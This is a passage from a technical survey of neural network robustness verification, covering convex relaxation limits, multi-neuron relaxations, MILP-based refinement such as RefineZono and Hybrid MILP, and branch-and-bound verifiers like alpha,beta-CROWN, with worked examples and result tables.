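The number of unstable neurons does not determine how loose a bound is, though. Zhu and colleagues show that Fast-Lin can be exact even when some neurons are unstable, provided the real network can reach the worst case that Fast-Lin finds. One can check this by running the corresponding image through the real network. If the image's margin equals the computed bound, the bound is exact.

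### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had published many verifiers that relax neurons one at a time. These verifiers differed mainly in the lines used to bound each ReLU. Salman and colleagues set out to find the best result any such verifier could achieve.

Salman and colleagues first showed that these verifiers all solve versions of one problem. Each verifier replaces an activation y = σ(z) with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on y, valid over some range of z. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all use straight lines as the bounds. Other researchers had started from the Lagrangian dual, which moves each constraint into the objective, weighted by a multiplier, instead of enforcing it. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so a dual verifier can stop optimizing early and its bound still holds. Salman and colleagues proved that,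 under mild conditions, the best multipliers give the same bound as the relaxed problem the dual was derived from. They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, without relaxing the activations first, does no better than the tightest relaxation of this kind.

For ReLU networks, the tightest relaxation of this kind uses the triangle at every unstable neuron, but solving the resulting linear program in full takes a lot of computation. Each triangle depends on the range of its neuron's input, so the solver works layer by layer and needs two linear programs per hidden neuron, one for each end of the range. It then solves one more for each wrong class. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which linear programming with triangles took between 34 and 1,523 times as long as Fast-Lin. Salman and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and used more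 than 22 CPU-years.

They compared this optimal program with a greedy verifier by Wong and Kolter, which sets the dual variables by a formula instead of solving for them. They also ran a PGD attack and an exact MILP solver with a one-hour time limit. Network A in the table has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and network B has two of 100 each. All the networks were trained on MNIST. The table gives accuracies in percent, converted from the reported error rates.

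| Network and training | ε | Certified, greedy | Certified, optimal program | Certified, exact solver | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89 | 73.59 | 86.52 | 89.94 |
| B, ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 | 79.63 |
| B, ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.05 | 5.96 | 46.63 |
| B, adversarial | 0.03 | 86.60 | 89.96 | 94.22 | 95.83 |
| B, adversarial | 0.05 | 66.91 | 76.71 | 88.62 | 93.94 |
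| B, adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 84.14 |
| A, adversarial | 0.1 | 32.50 | 39.86 | 69.19 | 88.49 |
| B, certified | 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 86.61 |
| B, certified | 0.2 | 58.33 | 62.50 | 63.67 | 66.15 |
| B, certified | 0.3 | 33.15 | 39.83 | 40.15 | 42.71 |
| B, certified | 0.4 | 12.11 | 16.38 | 16.83 | 18.15 |

On the networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the optimal program certified between 1.4 and 10.2 points more than the greedy verifier, closing between 3 and 36 percent of the gap between that verifier and the attack. Salman and colleagues say the improvement is not significant enough to close the gap, which is fair, although ten points is a real gain. For the adversarially trained network B at ε = 0.1, the optimal program still left 45.73 points undecided.

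The exact solver's results are the best direct evidence that undecided images tend to be robust. On that same network, the greedy verifier left 55.48 percentage points of the images undecided. The exact solver certified 36.97 of those points, found adversarial examples for 0.39, and timed out on the other 18.12. Of the images it settled, 99 percent were robust. The unsettled images may be harder cases, and a larger share of them may not be robust.

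The error can be large even in a network with one hidden layer. Network A has only one, so simple interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every hidden neuron's input, and no error can build up from layer to layer. The optimal program still certified 29.33 points less than the exact solver, and all of that loss comes from relaxing the 500 ReLUs separately.

For the networks given certified training with Wong and Kolter's bounds, by contrast, the exact solver reached a definite answer for every image, and the optimal program's result was within 2.8 points of the exact solver's.

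A second experiment included larger convolutional networks and CIFAR-10, but used only ten images per dataset. For each image, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify and the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for those with certified training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all networks. Again, solving the linear programs exactly made little difference.

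These results rule out a large gain from better tuning within the family, because no choice of slopes or dual variables lets a verifier certify an image on which the optimal program fails. A large gain from other relaxations remains possible, because the triangle is the tightest convex shape for one neuron but not for the whole network. A margin is a linear function of the network's outputs, so its minimum over a set is the same as its minimum over the smallest convex set containing that set. The tightest convex relaxation of the entire network would therefore give the exact margin, but as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out, computing it is no easier than solving the original problem. Many relaxations are tighter than the triangle but looser than this one, and several groups developed some that were still practical to compute.

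### Tightening a single neuron

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still relax one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation depends only on the range of the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, but theirs also uses the range of each input to that sum.

The toy network from the DeepPoly paper, described earlier, shows the benefit. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and its first two neurons compute p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle gives the upper bound p ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. The tightened relaxation gives two upper bounds, p ≤ x₁ + 1 and p ≤ x₂ + 1, whose average is the triangle's bound. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the true value of p is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 1. The bound p ≤ x₂ + 1 forces p to 0 there. For q, one of the new bounds is q ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding this to p ≤ 1 + x₂ gives p + q ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, while the triangle gives only p + q ≤ 3.

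In general, suppose a neuron has positive weights wᵢ and each input xᵢ lies in [Lᵢ, Uᵢ]. (Negative weights work the same way with the two ends swapped.) Choose a set I of inputs, and let ℓ(I) be the weighted sum, including the bias, when the inputs in I are at their lower ends and the rest are at their upper ends. If ℓ(I) is at least zero, but lowering one more input h would make it negative, then:

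y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h), where the sum runs over the inputs in I

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that these inequalities, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ Σ wᵢxᵢ + b (where b is the bias), describe the smallest convex set containing all the neuron's input-output pairs over the box of inputs. They also proved that the triangle can be looser than this set by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

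A neuron with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 such inequalities, and one with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰. A verifier doesn't have to list them, because it can find the one that a candidate solution violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers that use the new inequalities. OptC2V solves the linear program with triangle relaxations, then adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and needs no solver. It computes a bound and works out which neuron values produced it. If one of the new inequalities rules out a neuron's value, FastC2V replaces that neuron's upper line, and then it computes the bound again.

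The new inequalities are exact in the toy network because x₁ and x₂ vary independently. Deeper in a network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which usually vary together. The tightened relaxation still encloses these inputs in a box, so it loses the relationship between them.

### Bounding neurons jointly

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced another method, k-ReLU, which relaxes k neurons of the same layer together so that it can use known relationships between their inputs.

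The two neurons of the toy network share the same inputs, and their ReLUs receive s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. Each of these values ranges over [−2, 2], so separate relaxations allow (s, d) to be anywhere in a square. But s = d = 2 would require x₁ = 2, which is out of range. The possible pairs fill only the diamond |s| + |d| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the square.

From the diamond, Singh and colleagues derive one extra constraint on the outputs:

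2p + 2q − s − d ≤ 2

The constraint holds in all four on-off patterns. If both neurons are on, p = s and q = d, so the left side is s + d. If only p is on, it is s − d, and if only q is on, it is d − s. If both are off, it is −s − d. Each of these is at most 2 everywhere in the diamond. In terms of the original inputs, the constraint is p + q ≤ x₁ + 1, which again gives the exact maximum of 2. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the two separate triangles allow p = q = 1, but the joint constraint excludes this because it limits p + q to at most 1 there. Singh and colleagues' example has the same first two neurons and a third that computes p + 2q. The triangles bound the third neuron by 5. Adding the joint constraint lowers the bound to 4, which the neuron reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

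For a larger network, the verifier divides a layer's neurons into groups of k. It bounds every sum and difference of the inputs within a group, which takes 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. It then splits the resulting shape into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each on-off pattern of the neurons, computes the smallest convex set containing all of them, and passes that set's constraints to a linear programming solver. The computation needed for the convex set grows exponentially with k in the worst case, so for groups of five Singh and colleagues combined the constraints from groups of three.

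On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015, the volume of the box enclosing all ten outputs fell from about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with neurons relaxed separately to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. These reductions look so large because the volume is the product of ten output ranges. The average range became about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times with triples.

PRIMA extends the idea to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid. k-ReLU could handle only a small number of groups because it computed their joint convex sets exactly. Müller and colleagues replaced this step with a polynomial-time approximation, which let PRIMA process up to a hundred times as many groups. The groups typically contain three to five neurons and overlap, so one neuron can contribute to several joint constraints.

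### Gains and running times

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared these approaches on seven networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and excluding any the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images each verifier certified. "Triangle program" is the linear program that limits the single-neuron family, and kPoly is Singh and colleagues' verifier, which adds k-ReLU to DeepPoly. The last column gives the number of images the network still classified correctly under a PGD attack.

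| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Triangle program | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
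| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

The triangle program again improved only modestly on DeepPoly. On six of the seven networks, it closed between 6 and 14 percent of the gap between DeepPoly and the attack. The exception was the large convolutional network, which had undergone certified training. OptC2V closed between 32 and 66 percent of the gap across all seven, so the barrier applies to one family of relaxations, not to relaxation in general. Even so, the best verifier on each network left between 60 and 436 images undecided.

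FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six networks and took 5 to 57 seconds per image. OptC2V took 55 seconds to almost an hour. Singh and colleagues reported average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes for kPoly, but they used different machines.

Only part of kPoly's gain comes from joint relaxation, because on the four fully connected networks it also used an exact integer encoding for one layer. Singh and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on the first 100 images for the small MNIST convolutional network, where kPoly certified 20 images with separate relaxations and 35 with joint ones. Separate relaxations took 9 seconds per image, while kPoly with joint relaxations averaged 477 seconds on that network's full test.

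The gains were smaller on the largest networks in the study. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons and adversarial training, kPoly certified 459 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 421 for DeepPoly. On a residual network with 107,496 neurons and certified training, the count at ε = 8/255 rose only from 243 to 245. But that network classified only 290 of the 1,000 images correctly, so there was little room for improvement.

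Müller and colleagues reported that PRIMA certified up to 14 percent more images than earlier verifiers on ReLU networks, and up to 34 percent more on networks with other activations. They also reported that it ran up to ten times faster than the best earlier convex relaxations, and described it as competitive with the best branch-and-bound verifiers, which ran entirely on graphics processors.

Branch and bound has since become the main approach. It uses linear bounds like CROWN's, but splits unstable neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case. A neuron needs no relaxation once its state is fixed. α,β-CROWN and OVAL, the verifiers behind the recent certified results of Melis and colleagues and of De Palma, both work this way. They leave few images undecided on CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, so loose relaxations explain little of the gap there. But on De Palma's adversarially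 trained CIFAR-10 network, OVAL certified no images at 8/255, although many withstood AutoAttack. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that many of those images are robust, but the results come from MNIST networks with at most 500 hidden neurons, and nobody has yet confirmed the same pattern on a network the size of De Palma's.

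## Refining an abstraction with integer and linear programming

Fast enclosures leave many images undecided, and exact solvers take too long on large networks. A verifier can combine the two by computing an enclosure for the whole network and calling a solver only where extra precision is likely to matter. RefineZono, which Singh and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, does this with DeepZ's zonotopes and an off-the-shelf solver.

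### Encoding a ReLU exactly

A mixed integer linear program (MILP) asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded ReLU networks in this form with one extra variable a for each unstable neuron. If the neuron's input x lies in [l, u], its output y must satisfy:

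y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, y must be 0, and y ≥ x then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. If a = 1, y must equal x, and y ≥ 0 then allows only inputs that are zero or positive. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons don't need the variable a.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program (LP), which is much faster to solve. As a grows, the limit u·a rises and the limit x − l(1 − a) falls. They meet at a = (x − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(x − l)/(u − l). This is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, so the LP version of the encoding is the triangle relaxation. A verifier can switch between exact and relaxed treatment of a neuron by changing whether a must be a whole number.

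The solver's speed depends heavily on how tight the bounds l and u in the constraints are. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on a small convolutional MNIST network with certified training, and it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced each neuron's two bounds with a single symmetric range from −M to M, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. To get tight bounds without too much computation, they start with interval arithmetic and solve LPs only for neurons whose sign it doesn't determine.

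On small networks, an exact solver can determine whether each image has an adversarial example. At ε = 0.1, it found one for 4.38 percent of the MNIST test images on the same convolutional network and proved the network robust on all the others. For a network with this architecture trained for ε = 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.78 percent, but the true robust accuracy, computed by the solver, was 51.02 percent. Part of the gap between certified and empirical accuracy can therefore come from adversarial examples that the attack misses, although AutoAttack is stronger than the PGD attack used here.

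### The steps of RefineZono

RefineZono stores two things for each neuron. One is the zonotope formula, a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, and the other is a separate interval [l, u]. The true value must satisfy both. The verifier then works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It computes the zonotope formula for each neuron in the affine layer and reads off an interval.
2. It asks the solver for the smallest and largest value that selected neurons can take, given the constraints of all the layers so far, and narrows their intervals accordingly.
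3. It applies the ReLU rule with the narrowed intervals and moves to the next layer.

RefineZono doesn't call a solver for the first affine layer, because the zonotope bounds are already exact there. For the next few layers, it uses the exact MILP encoding. Each further layer adds more unstable neurons to the program, so RefineZono switches to the LP version at some depth, and it can use only the zonotope for the last layers. The user chooses how many layers use each method. Even layers without solver calls benefit from the tighter intervals computed for earlier layers.

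Narrower intervals help in the third step. For an unstable neuron with input x in [l, u], the ReLU rule produces the output λx + μ + μe, where e is a new noise symbol, λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)). Plotted against x, the possible outputs form a band, and raising l or lowering u shrinks its area. If the new interval no longer contains both positive and negative values, the neuron is stable and the rule adds no error.

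If the final zonotope does not prove robustness, the user can pass the whole network to the MILP solver, together with all the intervals computed so far. With unlimited time, this makes the verifier complete.

### A network with two inputs

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1]. (The numbering skips the neurons that only hold ReLU outputs.)

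- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₇ = ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₄) + 1 and x₈ = x₇ − 2
- x₁₁ = 2·ReLU(x₇) + ReLU(x₈) + 1.25 and x₁₂ = ReLU(x₇) − ReLU(x₈) + 1

The task is to prove that x₁₁ is always greater than x₁₂.

The zonotope starts with x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Then x₃ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which lies in [0, 2], so its ReLU changes nothing. But x₄ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ lies in [−1, 1] and is unstable. With λ = ½ and μ = ¼, its ReLU becomes 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. This formula can go as low as −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

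Substituting both outputs gives x₇ = 1.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.75e₂ − 0.25e₃. The absolute values of the noise symbols' coefficients add up to 1.25, so x₇ lies in [0.5, 3] and x₈ in [−1.5, 1]. DeepZ continues without a solver. It uses λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.3 for x₈, and gets x₁₁ ≥ 1.65 and x₁₂ ≤ 3.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which of the two values is larger.

RefineZono instead gives the solver an exact encoding of the network up to x₇ and x₈. When x₁ ≥ x₂, x₇ equals 2x₂ + 1, and otherwise it equals x₁ + x₂ + 1. The true minimum of x₇ is therefore 1, at x₂ = 0 for any x₁. The solver raises the lower bound of x₇ from 0.5 to 1 and that of x₈ from −1.5 to −1, which reduces the area of the band for x₈ from 1.5 to 1.

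The zonotope formulas with the smaller band give x₁₁ ≥ 1.5 and x₁₂ ≤ 3.5, which is not yet enough. The bound on x₁₁ is slightly worse than DeepZ's because the formula for x₈ still extends down to −1.5, where the new lower line is below the old one.

In the last layer, RefineZono uses the LP version, which includes the refined intervals as constraints. Since x₇ ≥ 1 and ReLU(x₈) ≥ 0, x₁₁ is at least 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. For x₁₂, the LP also has the constraint ReLU(x₈) ≥ x₇ − 2, so x₁₂ is at most x₇ − (x₇ − 2) + 1 = 3. The proof succeeds because x₁₁ is always greater than x₁₂.

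| Neuron | Range from DeepZ | Range from RefineZono | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₇ | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| x₈ | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x₁₁ | [1.65, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] |
| x₁₂ | [1.5, 3.6] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |

Other verifiers can prove this property without a solver. The margin x₁₁ − x₁₂ equals ReLU(x₇) + 2·ReLU(x₈) + 0.25. DeepZ's lower bound on this margin is −0.45, so DeepZ fails here too. But DeepPoly can use 0 as its lower line for ReLU(x₈), and since x₇ ≥ 0.5, the margin is then at least 0.75. The example shows how refinement works, but the property is hard to prove here because the zonotope allows negative ReLU outputs.

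### Dividing the solver's time

Refining a whole layer of p neurons takes 2p solver calls, so RefineZono limits the time for each call. While minimising a neuron's value, a MILP solver keeps a lower bound on the minimum. If the solver stops early, RefineZono uses this bound. It may be loose, but it is still valid, and so is any certificate based on it.

RefineZono ranks neurons to decide which get the most time. It first drops every neuron whose input can't be positive, since its ReLU always outputs zero. It ranks the rest twice, by the width of their interval, u − l, and by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights. A wide interval leaves more room for improvement, and large outgoing weights pass on more of the error. RefineZono then adds the two ranks and starts with the neurons that have the smallest sum.

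For the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILP in layers 2 to 4 and LP in later layers. They allowed up to one second per call for the top-ranked neurons, which included all the candidates in layer 2, a fifth of those in layer 3 and a twenty-fifth of those in layer 4. The remaining candidates were allowed half the average time that the top group had needed.

To test the rule, Singh and colleagues reversed the ranking on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The running time hardly changed, and the verifier failed to certify two images that it had certified with the original ranking. This is weak support for the rule, since the test set had at most 100 images. Every candidate also got some solver time under either ranking, so the test measured only the effect of giving the longer time limits to different neurons.

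### Complete verification of small networks

Singh and colleagues ran RefineZono as a complete verifier on two small networks. One, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, has 5 inputs and 305 neurons. They split the input region of a property known to be hard to verify into 6,300 smaller regions and proved the property on all of them in 227 seconds. Neurify, the previous fastest verifier according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), took more than four times as long.

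The other was an MNIST network with 160 neurons, at ε = 0.03. They compared zonotope bounds with the interval and LP bounds that Tjeng and colleagues had used, and ran the MILP solver on the images that these bounds left undecided. Verification took 28 seconds per image with zonotopes, 35 with LP and 123 with intervals. The improvement over LP is small, and Singh and colleagues had reimplemented both alternatives without the progressive switch from intervals to LP that Tjeng and colleagues recommend.

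In the same experiment, Singh and colleagues chose a radius at which DeepZ certified fewer than 40 percent of the images. The complete verifiers certified 85 percent, so more than 45 percent of the images were robust ones that DeepZ had left undecided.

### Ten networks too large for exact verification

Singh and colleagues then compared RefineZono with DeepZ and DeepPoly on ten larger networks. They used the first 100 test images for each network, excluding those it misclassified. The table gives the percentage certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. "Certified" training means DiffAI, which trains networks with bounds from abstract interpretation.

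| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 510 | certified | 0.07 | 38 (0.6) | 53 (0.3) | 53 (381) |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 610 | ordinary | 0.02 | 31 (0.6) | 47 (0.2) | 67 (194) |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 910 | ordinary | 0.02 | 28 (1.0) | 44 (0.3) | 59 (246) |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 1,210 | ordinary | 0.015 | 13 (1.8) | 32 (0.5) | 39 (567) |
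| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 1,810 | ordinary | 0.015 | 12 (3.7) | 30 (0.9) | 38 (826) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | ordinary | 0.12 | 7 (1.4) | 13 (6.0) | 21 (748) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | certified | 0.2 | 79 (7) | 78 (61) | 80 (193) |
| MNIST, largest convolutional | 88,500 | certified | 0.1 | 97 (133) | 97 (400) | 97 (665) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 100 | 610 | ordinary | 0.0012 | 31 (4.0) | 46 (0.6) | 46 (765) |
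| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | certified | 0.03 | 17 (5.8) | 21 (20) | 21 (550) |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six networks and the same number on four. Its largest gain was 20 percentage points, on the 6 × 100 MNIST network, where the average time rose from 0.2 to 194 seconds. Singh and colleagues did not report attacks on the same images, so their results don't show how many of the uncertified images are robust.

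The gains almost vanish on the two largest networks, but size may not be the reason. Both had certified training, and DeepZ alone already certified 97 percent of the images on the larger one. Singh and colleagues could not try a larger radius there because DeepZ became too slow. They also used the solver to refine only the fully connected layers, because the convolutional layers had too many candidate neurons. On the small convolutional MNIST network, this still raised the share of certified images from DeepZ's 7 percent to 21 percent. The experiment included no large network with ordinary training, the case that matters most for the gap between certified and empirical robustness.

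### Training matters more than neuron count

RefineZono took 193 seconds per image on the large convolutional network and 748 on the small one with the same solver settings, even though the large network has almost ten times as many neurons and was tested at a larger perturbation radius. The three slowest networks in the table all had ordinary training. Certified training leaves fewer unstable neurons, so the solver has fewer candidates to refine and easier programs to solve.

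Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable neurons directly. Their figures are averages over MNIST test images at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | certified, semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |
| Small convolutional | certified, LP bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
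| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional | certified, LP bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took almost 39 times as long to verify. Certified training does not guarantee fast verification, though. The slowest network to verify had only 500 ReLUs, but it had been trained against semidefinite bounds, a different kind of relaxation, and this left more than half of its neurons unstable.

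### Why one call per neuron does not scale

The number of solver calls grows with the number of neurons, and each call covers all the layers before the neuron being refined. Refining every neuron of the 88,500-neuron network would take 177,000 calls. At one second per call, that is about 49 hours per image on a single processor, or 56 years for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Calls within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order because each one needs the bounds from the previous layer.

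Bounding every neuron by LP is still slow. Singh and colleagues found that it took more than 20 minutes per image on the 9 × 200 network, before any MILP call, while RefineZono averaged 14 minutes in total. Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons, each needing its own programs.

Researchers therefore looked for other ways to make verifiers more precise. Singh and colleagues moved on to k-ReLU, which bounds groups of neurons jointly and was published at NeurIPS 2019. A referee for the conference judged its certificates better than RefineZono's. On a 6 × 200 MNIST network at ε = 0.015, the k-ReLU verifier kPoly certified 57.4 percent of 1,000 images, while RefineZono certified 39 percent of a smaller sample. Later verifiers used branch and bound on graphics processors, which replaced most solver calls with fast linear bounds.

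Recent work still applies more precise analysis to only a few selected neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes joint bounds only for a small subset of neurons, which it chooses using rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split.

### A return to small integer programs

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) revived solver-based refinement with a verifier called Hybrid MILP. Like RefineZono, it bounds neurons layer by layer. RefineZono's MILP calls encode every earlier unstable neuron exactly, whereas each Hybrid MILP call encodes only a few earlier ReLUs exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. A call with K exact ReLUs has at most 2ᴷ cases, regardless of network size.

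To choose the ReLUs, Hybrid MILP first solves an LP that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU. The solution gives each neuron an input and an output, and the relaxation error is the difference between that output and the true ReLU value of the input. Each neuron's score estimates how much this error affects the bound.

In the two-input network, minimising x₇ with triangles gives 0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. There x₄ is 0, but the LP sets its ReLU output to 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Encoding that ReLU exactly raises the bound by 0.5, to 1. When the solver maximises x₇ instead, the LP already uses the correct ReLU output, so the score is 0 and an exact encoding would gain nothing. A rule based on interval width and weight would rank the neuron the same in both cases.

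Liao and colleagues proved that their score never underestimates the improvement from encoding a single ReLU exactly. On one CIFAR-10 image, 4 ReLUs chosen by this score tightened a layer's bounds as much as 24 chosen by an earlier rule that multiplies interval width by outgoing weight.

Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then refines its analysis only for the images still undecided. Liao and colleagues tested it on the first 100 images for each of seven networks. Five are MNIST networks from Singh and colleagues' collection. The other two are CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network tested at ε = 2/255, and a residual network with certified training. Refined β-CROWN computes MILP bounds for neurons in early layers and then uses branch and bound. The last three columns give the percentage of undecided images.

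| Network | ReLUs | Survived attack (%) | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 90 | 50 | 13 | 13 |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 96 | 46 | 9 | 8 |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 800 | 86 | 58 | 21 | 15 |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 91 | 54 | 16 | 8 |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 94 | 50 | did not scale | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 62 | 20 | did not scale | 11 |
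| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 25 | 0 | not reported | 0 |

Hybrid MILP averaged between 46 and 417 seconds per image on the six harder networks. More time would not have helped the other methods much. On the 5 × 100 network, α,β-CROWN certified 33 percent of the images with a 10-second limit and 40 percent with a 2,000-second limit. A full MILP encoding also certified only 40 percent with a 10,000-second limit, whereas Hybrid MILP certified 77 percent.

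Across the five MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN left 258 images undecided, and Hybrid MILP certified 204 of them, or 79 percent. Most of those images were therefore robust, but α,β-CROWN had failed to prove it. Hybrid MILP also certified 9 of the 20 undecided images on CNN-B-Adv, a network more than 30 times larger than the ones Salman and colleagues could test with an exact solver. CNN-B-Adv is still fairly easy to certify. α,β-CROWN alone certified 42 percent of its images at 2/255, while OVAL certified only 1.2 percent at the same radius on De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7.

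## Branch and bound, cutting planes and semidefinite bounds

Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN, which replaces most solver calls with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked α,β-CROWN first among that year's tools.

### Optimised slopes

CROWN uses a fixed rule to set the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line to 0 or 1, although any value in between is also valid. α-CROWN instead adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the final bound.

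A function with one input shows the effect. Let g = ReLU(x), h = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y = g − 2h, for x in [−1, 1]. While x is negative, y is 0. It climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so its true minimum is 0. A lower bound on y needs a lower line for g and an upper line for h, because h counts negatively. The input of h lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so its upper line is (x + 1)/4. Substituting both lines gives:

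y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − ½)x − ½

If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side drops to −1 at one end of the interval. The best slope is α = ½, which cancels x and gives a bound of −0.5. Linear programming with the full triangle relaxation gives the same bound, because the relaxation allows g = 0 and h = ¼ at x = 0.

### Splitting a neuron

To improve on −0.5, the verifier splits on the sign of x, which decides whether g is on or off.

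- If x ≤ 0, then g = 0. The input of h lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so h is off as well and y is exactly 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then g = x. The input of h lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its upper line is now x/2, and y ≥ x − 2(x/2) = 0.

Both cases give 0, the true minimum.

The split was easy to use here because it restricts a single input. In an image classifier, a neuron's input is a weighted sum of many pixels or earlier neurons, so the part of the perturbation set that belongs to one case is no longer a box. CROWN can only minimise over the whole set, so it would ignore the split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the case where a neuron's input z is at least zero, β-CROWN subtracts βz from the linear bound. This never raises the bound inside the case, so the bound stays valid there. Outside the case, where the bound doesn't need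 to hold, z is negative, so subtracting βz raises the bound and can raise the minimum over the whole set. In the opposite case, where z ≤ 0, β-CROWN adds βz. It optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

The multipliers do not replace the step in the example that recomputed the range of h after the split. β-CROWN could also do this in principle, but it would take a lot of computation because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing implementations compute the hidden ranges once at the start and keep them fixed. In the example, this loses the whole benefit of the split. With the old upper line for h, the case x ≥ 0 gives y ≥ x/2 − ½, which is −1 at the excluded point x = −1. Subtracting x/2 raises the bound to −0.5, and no multiplier can raise it further.

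| Method | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Slope 0 or 1, no split | −1 |
| Slope ½, no split | −0.5 |
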